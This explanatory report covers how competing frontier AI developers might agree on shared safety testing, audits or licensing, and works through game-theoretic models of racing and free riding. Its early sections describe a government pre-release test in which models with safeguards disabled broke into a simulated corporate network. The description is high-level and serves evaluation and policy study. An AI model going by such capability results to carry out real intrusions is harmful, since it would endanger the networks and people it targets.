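# When competing AI developers agree on shared safety testing or licensing

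## What developers would have to agree on, and why rivalry stands in the way

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. They test their own models for dangerous abilities before release. Governments, outside researchers and some of the companies have proposed that developers use the same tests, open their models to outside examiners, or submit to an authority that could refuse a licence. Competing firms in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have faced similar proposals for a century, with mixed results.

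Few companies qualify as frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. It compares the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Microsoft and Amazon. The one-year limit is generous, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which makes the model Kimi K3, arguably fall within it too.

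### What a pre-release test looks like

A pre-release safety test checks whether a model can do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards fail, before customers can use it. Cyberattack is the clearest example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government department, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and set AI models to break into it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no password, and had to take control of the research department's machines by recovering their administrator's scrambled password. The designers had not planted any weaknesses for the models to find.

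Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, but an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same performance from them. The network also had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks better tools or larger budgets would have raised the scores.

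The timing of a test matters as much as its result. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. AISI had no power to delay the launch, whatever it found. Agreeing to a shared test is very different from agreeing to a licence, and there are several kinds of agreement between the two.

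### A scale of agreement

| Step | What the rivals accept | Time | Secrecy | Freedom to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | They tell one another how they test | Some staff hours | Slight, though a method can hint at what a model can do | Untouched |
| Common tests | They treat scores on the same tests as comparable | Days or weeks per model, months to build a test | Weaknesses show up beside those of rivals | Untouched in law, though a bad score embarrasses |
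| Testing each other's models | They let competitors probe their systems | Days to weeks, on both sides | A competitor learns where the model fails | Untouched in law |
| Outside audit | An independent examiner sees non-public records | Weeks to years | High | The company still decides, with a written finding on file |
| Certification | A body attests that they meet a standard, and can withdraw its word | The audit, plus repairs, repeated as models change | High | An uncertified release is lawful but loses some customers |
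| Licence | They may not train or release a model without permission | As long as the authority takes | Whatever the authority demands | None until permission comes |

The weakest form of agreement is already common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published some initial, non-binding best practices.

Common tests are harder to agree on, partly because somebody has to own them. Scale AI, a data company, built a test called DualChem with the US government's AI testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale has run it on roughly 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely, so a developer that accepts such a test is scored on questions it cannot inspect.

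Tests also become less useful as models improve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The network can still be used to distinguish strong models from weaker ones, but the strongest now differ only in the time and money they need to solve it, so someone must pay for a replacement.

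So far governments have paid for much of this testing. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). When a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), government testers don't need its agreement, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on a single benchmark, which measures how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack.

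OpenAI and Anthropic have tried the next step and assessed each other's systems. Outside audit goes further into a company's affairs, and how far depends on the audit. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels:

- A limited audit typically takes a few weeks. The auditor queries several versions of one system and sees a small amount of non-public information about it.
- A moderate audit takes months at least. The auditor reads internal safety documents and records of decisions, and interviews staff from several departments.
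- A high-assurance audit runs for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything that causes concern.
- A very-high-assurance audit is continuous, and its purpose is to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

In January 2026 they judged that nobody could yet carry out either of the last two. Most outside evaluators then had no more access than an ordinary user. They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems, which makes auditing a recurring expense.

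Certification adds a public verdict. The usual precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products. Manufacturers pay for its certification when buyers avoid goods that lack it. Licensing goes further by prohibiting sale without approval, whatever buyers would choose. The United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before sale after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

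The order of the scale is approximate, because a company might well prefer a light licence that requires a few pages of paperwork to having a competitor's engineers look for faults in its best model.

### Why each company hesitates

Any step on the scale can become what political scientists call a regime, meaning the rules, norms and procedures that rivals expect one another to follow in one area. Taxi drivers at a station have a small one. The car at the front takes the next passenger, and if a driver jumps the queue, the others complain.

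AI developers would have to build a shared system of safety testing or licensing despite a collective-action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines this as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would benefit from defecting. For example, everyone at a concert could see well sitting down, but once the front row stands, everyone behind has to stand too, and they all end up less comfortable with the same view as before.

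All three were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They argue that careful development takes money and time, rules out some profitable products, and may make a company lose the advantage of being first. Suppose one of several close competitors cuts its testing from eight weeks to two. It can now expect to finish earlier, and the others can expect to drop a place, so they cut their own testing to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before but with riskier products, and they may all prefer the outcome they gave up.

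Formal models of such races describe the conditions under which rivals cut safety, but even the informal argument assumes that coming first is worth a good deal. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait for clearer rules, and some studies find that they often do better. The paper explicitly analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios.

They also ask why drug companies, which race to market as well, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make a drug company pay for much of the harm it does. If that is right, rivalry becomes dangerous when it occurs in an industry where most of the harm from an accident falls on others.

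Not every collective-action problem is worth solving. A price war is a collective-action problem for sellers, but it benefits their customers, and antitrust law exists to stop firms from cooperating to end it. An agreement among AI developers must therefore be limited to safety. Cooperation here means that every company maintains an acceptable level of care while still trying to build the better product.

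A company that leaves safety work to others is a free rider, because it benefits without paying its share. Free riding is easiest when the benefit is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting, for example, also benefits residents who didn't help pay for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefit, which spreads to everyone, so companies left to themselves will probably spend too little on safety.

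A club good differs from a public good only in that its providers can exclude people. Subscription television is a club good because one more viewer takes nothing from the others, but a household that doesn't pay can't watch. The difference matters when designing any agreement. Public trust in AI is close to a public good among developers, since a careless company benefits from it as much as a careful one. A respected certificate is a club good because the issuer can refuse it to a company that fails the standard.

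If only some developers pay for audits, Brundage and colleagues point out, those developers bear a cost that their rivals avoid, while the public stays exposed to the least careful company. A rule that binds every company can reduce this disadvantage. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of the European Union's ban on lead solder in electronics. Manufacturers that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from those that did not, because the latter could no longer sell in the EU. Licensing is the strictest option, but it gives developers a protection that voluntary testing does not, because it restricts their competitors' freedom to release as well as their own.

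### Signing, complying and improving safety

Rival companies may sign an agreement without following it, or follow it without making anyone safer. Whether they sign, whether they comply and whether safety improves are therefore separate questions.

Two agreements from 2026 show why counting signatures is a poor way to judge a company's willingness to cooperate. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. But Google and Meta did sign the Trump administration's AI accord, along with OpenAI, Anthropic,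 Nvidia and SpaceX.

The accord is easier to check. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to see what the auditor may look at. A company could meet the deadline with an audit that examines very little.

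Improved safety is the hardest effect to establish. There is some direct evidence, since British and American government testers have found faults in unreleased models that the developers then fixed before launch. But the companies might have caught some of those faults themselves. Comparing signatories with non-signatories does not solve the problem, because careful companies may be the most likely to sign, and the agreement would then get credit for care they already took. Members can also comply fully with a standard without improving safety if it requires only what they already did.

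### Why these industries, and what they can prove

There is little evidence from AI itself, because the companies made their first joint pledges to governments in 2023 and several of the current deadlines have not arrived. Older industries have longer records, but the only fair comparisons are with those in which one firm's accident harms its competitors. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, set back the whole American nuclear industry, including utilities that had run their reactors well. AI developers could plausibly suffer from one another's failures in the same way.

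Four industries fit, and their agreements differ in strength. American aviation leaders campaigned for the 1926 federal law that introduced some mandatory certification. Nuclear utilities responded to Three Mile Island by creating and funding a private inspectorate that evaluates every member's plants. The chemical industry wrote a voluntary code, Responsible Care, which for years relied largely on companies' own reports. Only some firms that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The set has to include weak outcomes because a study of successes alone could not show how many failures had the same features. The report also covers three groups of AI cases: pledges to governments, joint testing, and binding law.

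Every industry chosen for this comparison faces some shared loss from accidents, so the comparison cannot show whether rivals would agree without such a loss. If some of these industries still ended with a weak agreement, then shared loss is not enough to produce a strong one. The cases are also not fully independent of one another. OpenAI cited the nuclear inspectorate as an example in 2019, and the standards body that it is now exploring with Anthropic and Google takes a US financial regulator as its model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

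Even a few cases can test the claim that rivals never adopt binding rules unless a government threatens to impose them, because one clear counterexample would disprove it. But seven cases that differ in a dozen ways cannot show how much the threat of a law raises the odds of agreement, or how many accidents a licence prevents.

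## Free-riding and racing: models of when rivals cut safety

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of free riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose ten fishing villages would benefit equally from a lighthouse. A village that builds it pays the whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, so it will build alone only if the total benefit is more than ten times the cost. With two villages, the total benefit would only have to be more than twice the cost. Small groups therefore provide shared goods more easily than large ones, and their members can also more easily see who has not paid.

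Groups with one dominant member may do better still. If a large port owns most of the ships, it may build the lighthouse for its own benefit, and the villages will use it for free. Olson thought this was common and described it as the small exploiting the great.

Large groups usually need what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. The American Medical Association's lobbying benefited all American doctors, including nonmembers. But members also got its journal and its help against malpractice suits, and Olson argued that benefits like these kept doctors in the association. A safety certificate that customers valued could similarly give AI developers a reason to take part in shared testing.

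There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so Olson's theory that small groups provide collective goods more easily than large ones gives some grounds for optimism. But an AI developer that spends two months on testing may lose customers to one that releases at once, a risk that a village building a lighthouse doesn't face. A model of shared testing therefore needs to include both free riding and racing, as separate temptations.

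### Two firms and one release

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that would earn 100. Testing a model costs c = 10. An untested release has probability p of causing an accident that damages the whole industry and costs each company L, so each untested release costs each company pL = 6 on average. A company that skips testing while its rival tests reaches customers first and takes g = 8 from the rival. The table gives the first company's profit, then the rival's.

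| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 90, 90 | 76, 102 |
| **Company skips** | 102, 76 | 88, 88 |

If only one company skips testing, it gains 8 from new customers and loses 6 to accident risk, so it earns 100 + 8 − 6 = 102. Its rival pays 10 for testing, loses 8 in customers and bears the same accident risk, which leaves 100 − 10 − 8 − 6 = 76. If both skip testing, neither gains customers and each bears the risk from two untested releases, which leaves 100 − 12 = 88.

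A company earns 12 more by skipping testing than by testing, whether its rival tests (102 against 90) or skips (88 against 76). Both companies therefore skip and earn 88 each, although they would each earn 90 if both tested.

An agreement to test is useful to the companies if the risk they both avoid is worth more than the test. Each company avoids 2pL and pays c, so this requires pL > c/2. The agreement is unstable if a company gains by breaking it. Skipping saves c, wins g and costs the company pL, so breaking the agreement pays when pL < c + g. Agreements are both useful and unstable when

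c/2 < pL < c + g

which in this example means between 5 and 18. Below 5, the companies do better if neither tests, although the public may disagree. Above 18, each company tests without being asked. If there were no customers to win by skipping, the upper limit would be 10 instead of 18. Racing therefore makes the band more than twice as wide.

Racing also weakens Olson's point about dominant members. An untested release costs the two companies 12 in total. Suppose one company has nine-tenths of the market and bears nine-tenths of that loss, or 10.8. If testing didn't lose it any customers, it would pay 10 for a test regardless of what its small rival did. But if testing could also cost it 8 in lost business, the dominant company would skip the test too.

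### Repetition and fines

AI developers release new models every few months, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose each company keeps testing as long as the other does, and stops forever after the first breach. A company that breaks the agreement earns 12 more in that round but 2 less in every later round (88 instead of 90).

Whether this is worth it depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a profit of 1 in the next round. The agreement holds if

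90 ≥ (1 − δ) × 102 + δ × 88

and so if δ is at least 12/14, or about 0.86. A company has to be fairly patient to give up 12 now for the sake of 2 a round.

The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a company believes there is a one-in-five chance that this release will settle the competition for good, δ cannot exceed 0.8 and the agreement fails. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single encounter than a repeated one.

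Slow detection has a similar effect. If the rival needs two rounds to discover that a company has stopped testing, the company earns 102 in both rounds before the punishment starts, and the required discount factor rises to about 0.93.

A fine can deter breaches even in a single round. If an inspector catches half of all breaches, the expected fine is half the stated one, so the stated fine must be above 24 to outweigh the gain of 12. If the inspector catches only one breach in ten, the fine must be above 120, which is more than the company earns from the release.

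Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic about repetition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that repetition sustains cooperation only if players are patient enough, the game repeats forever and everyone observes everyone else's actions perfectly, and that AI development fails these conditions. The last two conditions are too strict. If the companies in the example are patient, they can cooperate even when they observe each other's actions two rounds late, and a high enough chance of another round can replace the infinite future.

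Agreements are also easier to enforce when there are few labs. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a paid go-between that would arrange deals between AI labs and exclude any lab that went around it. With few labs, each can expect to deal with the others again, so each has more to lose from exclusion. Kapelko compares the labs to diamond dealers, who have long enforced their own agreements this way. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a dealer can inspect a diamond more easily than a lab can check whether a rival has kept its side of a deal.

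### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate. All of them appear in the example.

| Factor | In the example | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The chance a company gives to its rival testing | Evidence about what the rival is doing |
| Shared upside | The 90 that each earns if both test | Cheaper tests, or customers who pay more for tested models |
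| Low exposure | The 76 left to a company that tests alone | Early warning that the rival has stopped |
| Low advantage | The 102 earned by skipping alone | Fines, or liability for accidents |
| Shared downside | The 88 that each earns if both skip | A larger expected loss from accidents |

They combine the factors in one condition. If a company thinks its rival will test with probability t, it should test when

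90t + 76(1 − t) > 102t + 88(1 − t)

With these numbers the condition never holds, because the right-hand side is always 12 larger than the left. In a single round, a company would therefore skip testing even if it were certain its rival would test.

Trust starts to matter when the companies meet repeatedly. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each company either follows the conditional rule above or never tests, two companies that follow the rule earn 900 each in total. A company that never tests earns 894 against a rival that follows the rule, and 880 against one that never tests either. A company that follows the rule against a rival that never tests earns 868, which is 12 less than if it had never tested, because it takes time to respond to its rival. Following the rule is therefore the better choice if a company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to follow it too.

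Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but does not want to be the only one cooperating. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described their own position in roughly these terms in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though saying so did not commit them to anything.

The size of the shared loss has a large effect on whether rivals keep testing. If the expected loss from an untested release rises from 6 to 8, a company that skips testing alone earns 100, while skipping together earns only 84. The discount factor needed to sustain testing then falls from 0.86 to 0.625. So companies should find it easier to agree when they fear accidents more, even if they are no more patient or trusting.

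All these values are the companies' own estimates. A company that puts its expected loss at 4 will see no reason for an agreement, and a more worried rival will know this and expect it to skip. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about AI risks, which might change the outcome without a change in the law. This helps only if the companies are underestimating the risk.

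### Races with a finishing line

In the example, a rival's head start is worth a fixed 8. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, considers a more extreme case, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything.

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory. At full enmity, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

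Suppose there are two teams with full enmity, and skill and safety both run from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 1/2 in the model's equilibrium, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both skill levels, the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead in skill, because with any more safety, it could lose to a weaker team that took no precautions. When skill levels are drawn at random, the lead averages 1/3, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

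Knowing more about rivals can be dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it cuts only moderately. A team that knows it has a narrow lead has to cut almost all its safety precautions to keep it. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but large leads are too rare to offset the added risk when leads are narrow.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With four teams that know nothing about their skill, each chooses a safety level of 1/4, and the chance rises from 50% to 75%. If they know one another's skill, the chance is 80%, because the gap between the best two of four teams tends to be smaller than the gap between two teams. The effect is weaker when differences in skill are large compared with what a team can gain by taking risks.

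Olson and Armstrong's group therefore both favour small numbers of participants, but for different reasons. In Olson's model, each member of a small group receives a larger share of the benefit, while in the Armstrong group's model, a team with fewer rivals is less likely to have a close competitor. A merger between two developers would still not necessarily be safer, because it could also produce a leader with a smaller lead over the third developer.

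In Tan's (2025) model, as summarized by Kapelko, a large shared loss may fail to stop a race. Two companies each decide whether to lead or follow, and both suffer the same loss if the AI goes wrong. That loss cancels out when a company compares leading with following. The point at which it starts to race therefore depends on the cost of development, the follower's share of the prize and the chance of success, but not on the size of the loss.

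For example, suppose development costs 10, the follower would get 20% of the value, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe and each company would lose 100 in a disaster. By Tan's formulas, the companies race once the prize is worth about 21, but the leader expects to profit only if it is worth at least about 47. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "Suicide Region", the companies race even though they expect to lose money. This happens because each company assumes the other will go ahead anyway, so the model is a poor guide to situations where one company's restraint might lead the other to stop.

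In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues examine when regulation would help. In their evolutionary model, developers tend to adopt the strategy of whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best one. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some do whatever their rival did last. Unsafe development is faster but risks a setback.

If a race can be won soon, the result depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is high, careless developers do so badly that safe development spreads without regulation. When the risk is low, unsafe development spreads and leaves developers better off as a group, so regulation would only slow them down. Regulation helps when the risk is in between, because unsafe development then spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe. These three ranges correspond to those in the two-firm example, where the middle one runs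 from 5 to 18.

Han and colleagues find that in a long race, developers are too cautious under some conditions, and encouraging them to take risks would raise welfare. But the model counts only the developers' own payoffs as welfare, so harm to bystanders could justify regulation at levels of risk where the developers would do better without it.

### Rivals who can respond to each other

Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, but real companies can slow down, watch what their competitors do and speed up again. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), comes closer to this by letting each of two firms decide when to stop developing, although a firm that has stopped can't start again.

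The hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, rises as the leading firm's technology advances. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. A firm that stops advancing its technology still earns from what it already has, and once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point, the percentage gain in profit from slightly better technology no longer exceeds the hazard rate, even if the rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. The race can still go further than a monopolist would take it.

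The argument fails if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops alone then falls behind for a long time before its rival responds, so both may reasonably keep going. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

In another version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With an intermediate amount, they may either stop at once or race forever, and with a lot of trust, endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely. Better monitoring can make matters worse at the intermediate level, because a firm that will quickly find out when its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. Even faster monitoring removes this problem.

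Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) lets the firms pause and resume as often as they like. The state of the race at any moment consists of three numbers, which are the two firms' capabilities, A₁ and A₂, and a safety threshold, X. The threshold might represent progress in safety research. It rises at a fixed speed, v, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Risk depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold:

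D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

The hazard rate is zero when D is zero or less. When D is positive, the rate is λ₀ + φ(D), where λ₀ is a possible jump at the threshold and φ rises with D, but never at an increasing rate. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. "Racing" means developing at top speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with the threshold, where there is no risk.

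The paper summarises the danger by an effective hazard, λₑ. This is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the real, rising one. There are three cases:

- If λₑ < (1 − v)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium. If the firms start level at the threshold, no equilibrium based only on the current state keeps them pacing forever.
- If λₑ is between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
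- If λₑ > (1 − v)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A firm that races instead of pacing gains 1 − v in speed. If both firms race, each profits from its own progress but loses from its rival's, so the gain is worth α − β per unit of capability. If only one firm races, the gain is worth α per unit. The two limits therefore differ because a firm's progress takes profit from its rival, the effect that g represented in the two-firm example.

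The middle case is less gloomy than a single round of that example, because the firms can respond to each other. If α = 2, β = 1 and v = 1/2, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between these limits, with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. The leader slows down if its rival will join it in pacing after catching up. If the rival will always race, the leader races at once, because that earns it 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down until the rival catches up.

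Joint racing is the only possible outcome under narrower conditions than the first case suggests. The firms must start level at the threshold, λₑ must be below the lower limit, and they must also discount the future heavily. If r is the rate at which they discount it, the paper's theorem requires

r + λₑ > (α² + β²)/(α − β)

With α = 2 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 5. The paper's example uses r = 3, and λₑ would have to be below 0.5, so the condition fails. Permanent pacing would still be impossible, but the theorem would not rule out an intermediate outcome, such as a partial slowdown.

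Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that uses a model internally before releasing it reveals its new capabilities only after a delay. During that delay, it can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can't remove. If the risk is high enough, pacing survives any delay, but in the middle range of risk it survives only if the delay is below some maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

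This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, but Armstrong's teams can use what they learn about a rival's strength only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up, which deters it from doing so. Publishing the results of shared tests should therefore help companies that expect to keep competing for years, but it could be harmful if they think the next model will decide the race.

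*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* leaves out several things that matter for shared testing. In its model, safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so neither can free-ride on the other's safety research. The model has two firms with identical prospects, no new competitors and no government. Every disaster in the model is total, whereas most real accidents would leave the companies in business with a damaged reputation. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they cared about the public too, pacing would be easier to sustain.

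### People in an artificial race

These models are difficult to test on real AI companies, but ordinary people can play a simplified race for money. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing against one other company.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or the two shared it if they tied. A winner who had chosen unsafe development might lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, multiplied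 by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 90% group took no fewer risks than those in the 60% group, and players who had preferred riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose the unsafe option. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose the unsafe option somewhat more often than the others.

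Their other findings come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that players tended to follow their rival. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make it look as if the players were copying each other. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in their comparable main analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

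The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this effect was only just significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After players had chosen unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

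The game's rules may explain some of the risk-taking. A single unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose safe, and it added little to the chance of losing everything. Players in the 10% group had no collective-action problem to solve, because two who always chose unsafe could expect to earn about 61 each, slightly more than the 59 each for two who always chose safe.

Above all, a player's risk-taking never exposed the rival to an accident. The rival could lose the prize and a small part of each round's earnings, but only the player who took the risks could lose everything because of them. The experiment therefore tests racing, not free riding, and can't show whether people would hold back for fear of an accident that hurt everyone. It does suggest that raising the penalty for carelessness may have less effect than expected if there is still a large prize for being slightly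 ahead. The players were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, and company boards might behave differently.

### When safety pays for itself

All these models assume that a company gains something by neglecting safety. Many companies would object that safety is good for business. The two-firm example allows for this, because testing is the better choice whatever the rival does if pL is greater than c + g. If the expected loss from an untested release is 20 instead of 6, a company whose rival tests earns 88 by skipping and 90 by testing. If the rival skips, it earns 60 by skipping and 62 by testing. Both companies will therefore test with or without an agreement.

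Customers could also bring this about. In the example, a company gains 8 in business by skipping tests. If buyers preferred tested models, it might lose 5 instead. It would then earn 89 if it alone skipped, so testing would be worthwhile even with the original accident risk of 6. The models cannot show whether speed or safety wins more customers, because the answer is one of their assumptions.

Liability works in a similar way, but it falls mainly on the company responsible. In the original example, a company would no longer gain by skipping if doing so exposed it to more than 12 in expected damages, on top of its share of the industry's loss.

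Askell and colleagues accept that companies have these reasons to be careful, but doubt that the reasons are strong enough in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and companies may be overconfident. Much of the harm could also fall on people who are not customers, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian.

The largest accidents cause a further problem, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company is fully liable for an untested model that has a 2% chance of causing damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 20, which should be enough to make the company test. But if the company is worth only 300, it will go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid. Its own expected loss is then 2% of 300, or 6, so it will skip the test. Higher damages wouldn't change its decision. Compulsory insurance might, if the insurer could afford to pay and charged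 more to cover an untested model.

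## What a shared institution offers its members

Two companies that would both profit from safety testing could sign a contract covering only their next releases. A standing body with rules, staff and regular meetings costs more, and the companies would have to agree on how to run it before they could agree on any tests. The political scientist Robert Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, asked why governments still set up such bodies for matters like trade and exchange rates.

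His answer is a functional account, which explains an institution by the problems it solves for its members. He took many of his ideas from economists who studied small groups of competing firms, so it is reasonable to apply them to companies.

### Information, bargaining and the future

Keohane starts from a result of the economist Ronald Coase, which he illustrates in *After Hegemony* (1984) with a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would need $20,000 to protect its washing. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off.

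Bargains like this need no institution if legal rights are clear, everyone has perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane argues that an institution can help its members when at least one of these conditions is missing, and governments lack all three. AI developers have one advantage over governments, which is that they can sue each other for breach of contract. But a court would struggle to judge whether a company had tested a model properly, and information and negotiation would still be expensive.

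The market for used cars shows how a lack of information can prevent a deal that both sides want. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer less to allow for the risk, and owners of good cars decide not to sell. A developer that tests thoroughly similarly struggles to prove it to its rivals, who then have less reason to test thoroughly in return. A shared body could run the same tests on everyone's models and report the results.

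An agreement can also create problems. A company that had passed a shared test might stop looking for dangers the test left out, just as people who have insured their property may take less care of it. The most eager members may also have the least to offer. Keohane's example is that weak states gain more than strong ones from pooling research, but the pooled research is worth little without the strong states' contributions. He also expects secretive governments to find cooperation harder, because potential partners can't judge their intentions. A secretive AI developer might fail to reassure its rivals for the same reason, even if it was honest.

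A standing body makes each new agreement easier to negotiate. Suppose AI developers need 3 units of effort to negotiate a separate agreement, but only 1 within a body that took 10 to set up. The body saves effort overall once they make more than five agreements. Keohane therefore expects more demand for institutions where many issues affect one another. Safety testing fits this fairly well, since a decision about who may examine an unreleased model for hacking skills also affects who may examine it for knowledge of biological weapons. Members can also trade concessions, with a company giving way on one test to get another it wants.

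A member loses more by cheating when one promise is tied to others. Without the postwar trade agreement known as GATT, a discriminatory tariff might have caused a dispute about only one product. Keohane points out that under GATT, such a tariff broke a general rule and justified retaliation. In the two-firm example, the companies needed a discount factor of at least 0.86 to keep testing. If they also exchanged warnings about cyberattacks, worth 2 a round to each, and a company that skipped testing lost those warnings too, a discount factor of 0.75 would be enough.

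Once members have a good source of information about one another, they have a reason to keep it. Keohane draws here on a model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which firms need much better conditions to start cooperating than to continue. An AI standards body might therefore survive a period of intense competition in which nobody could have founded it.

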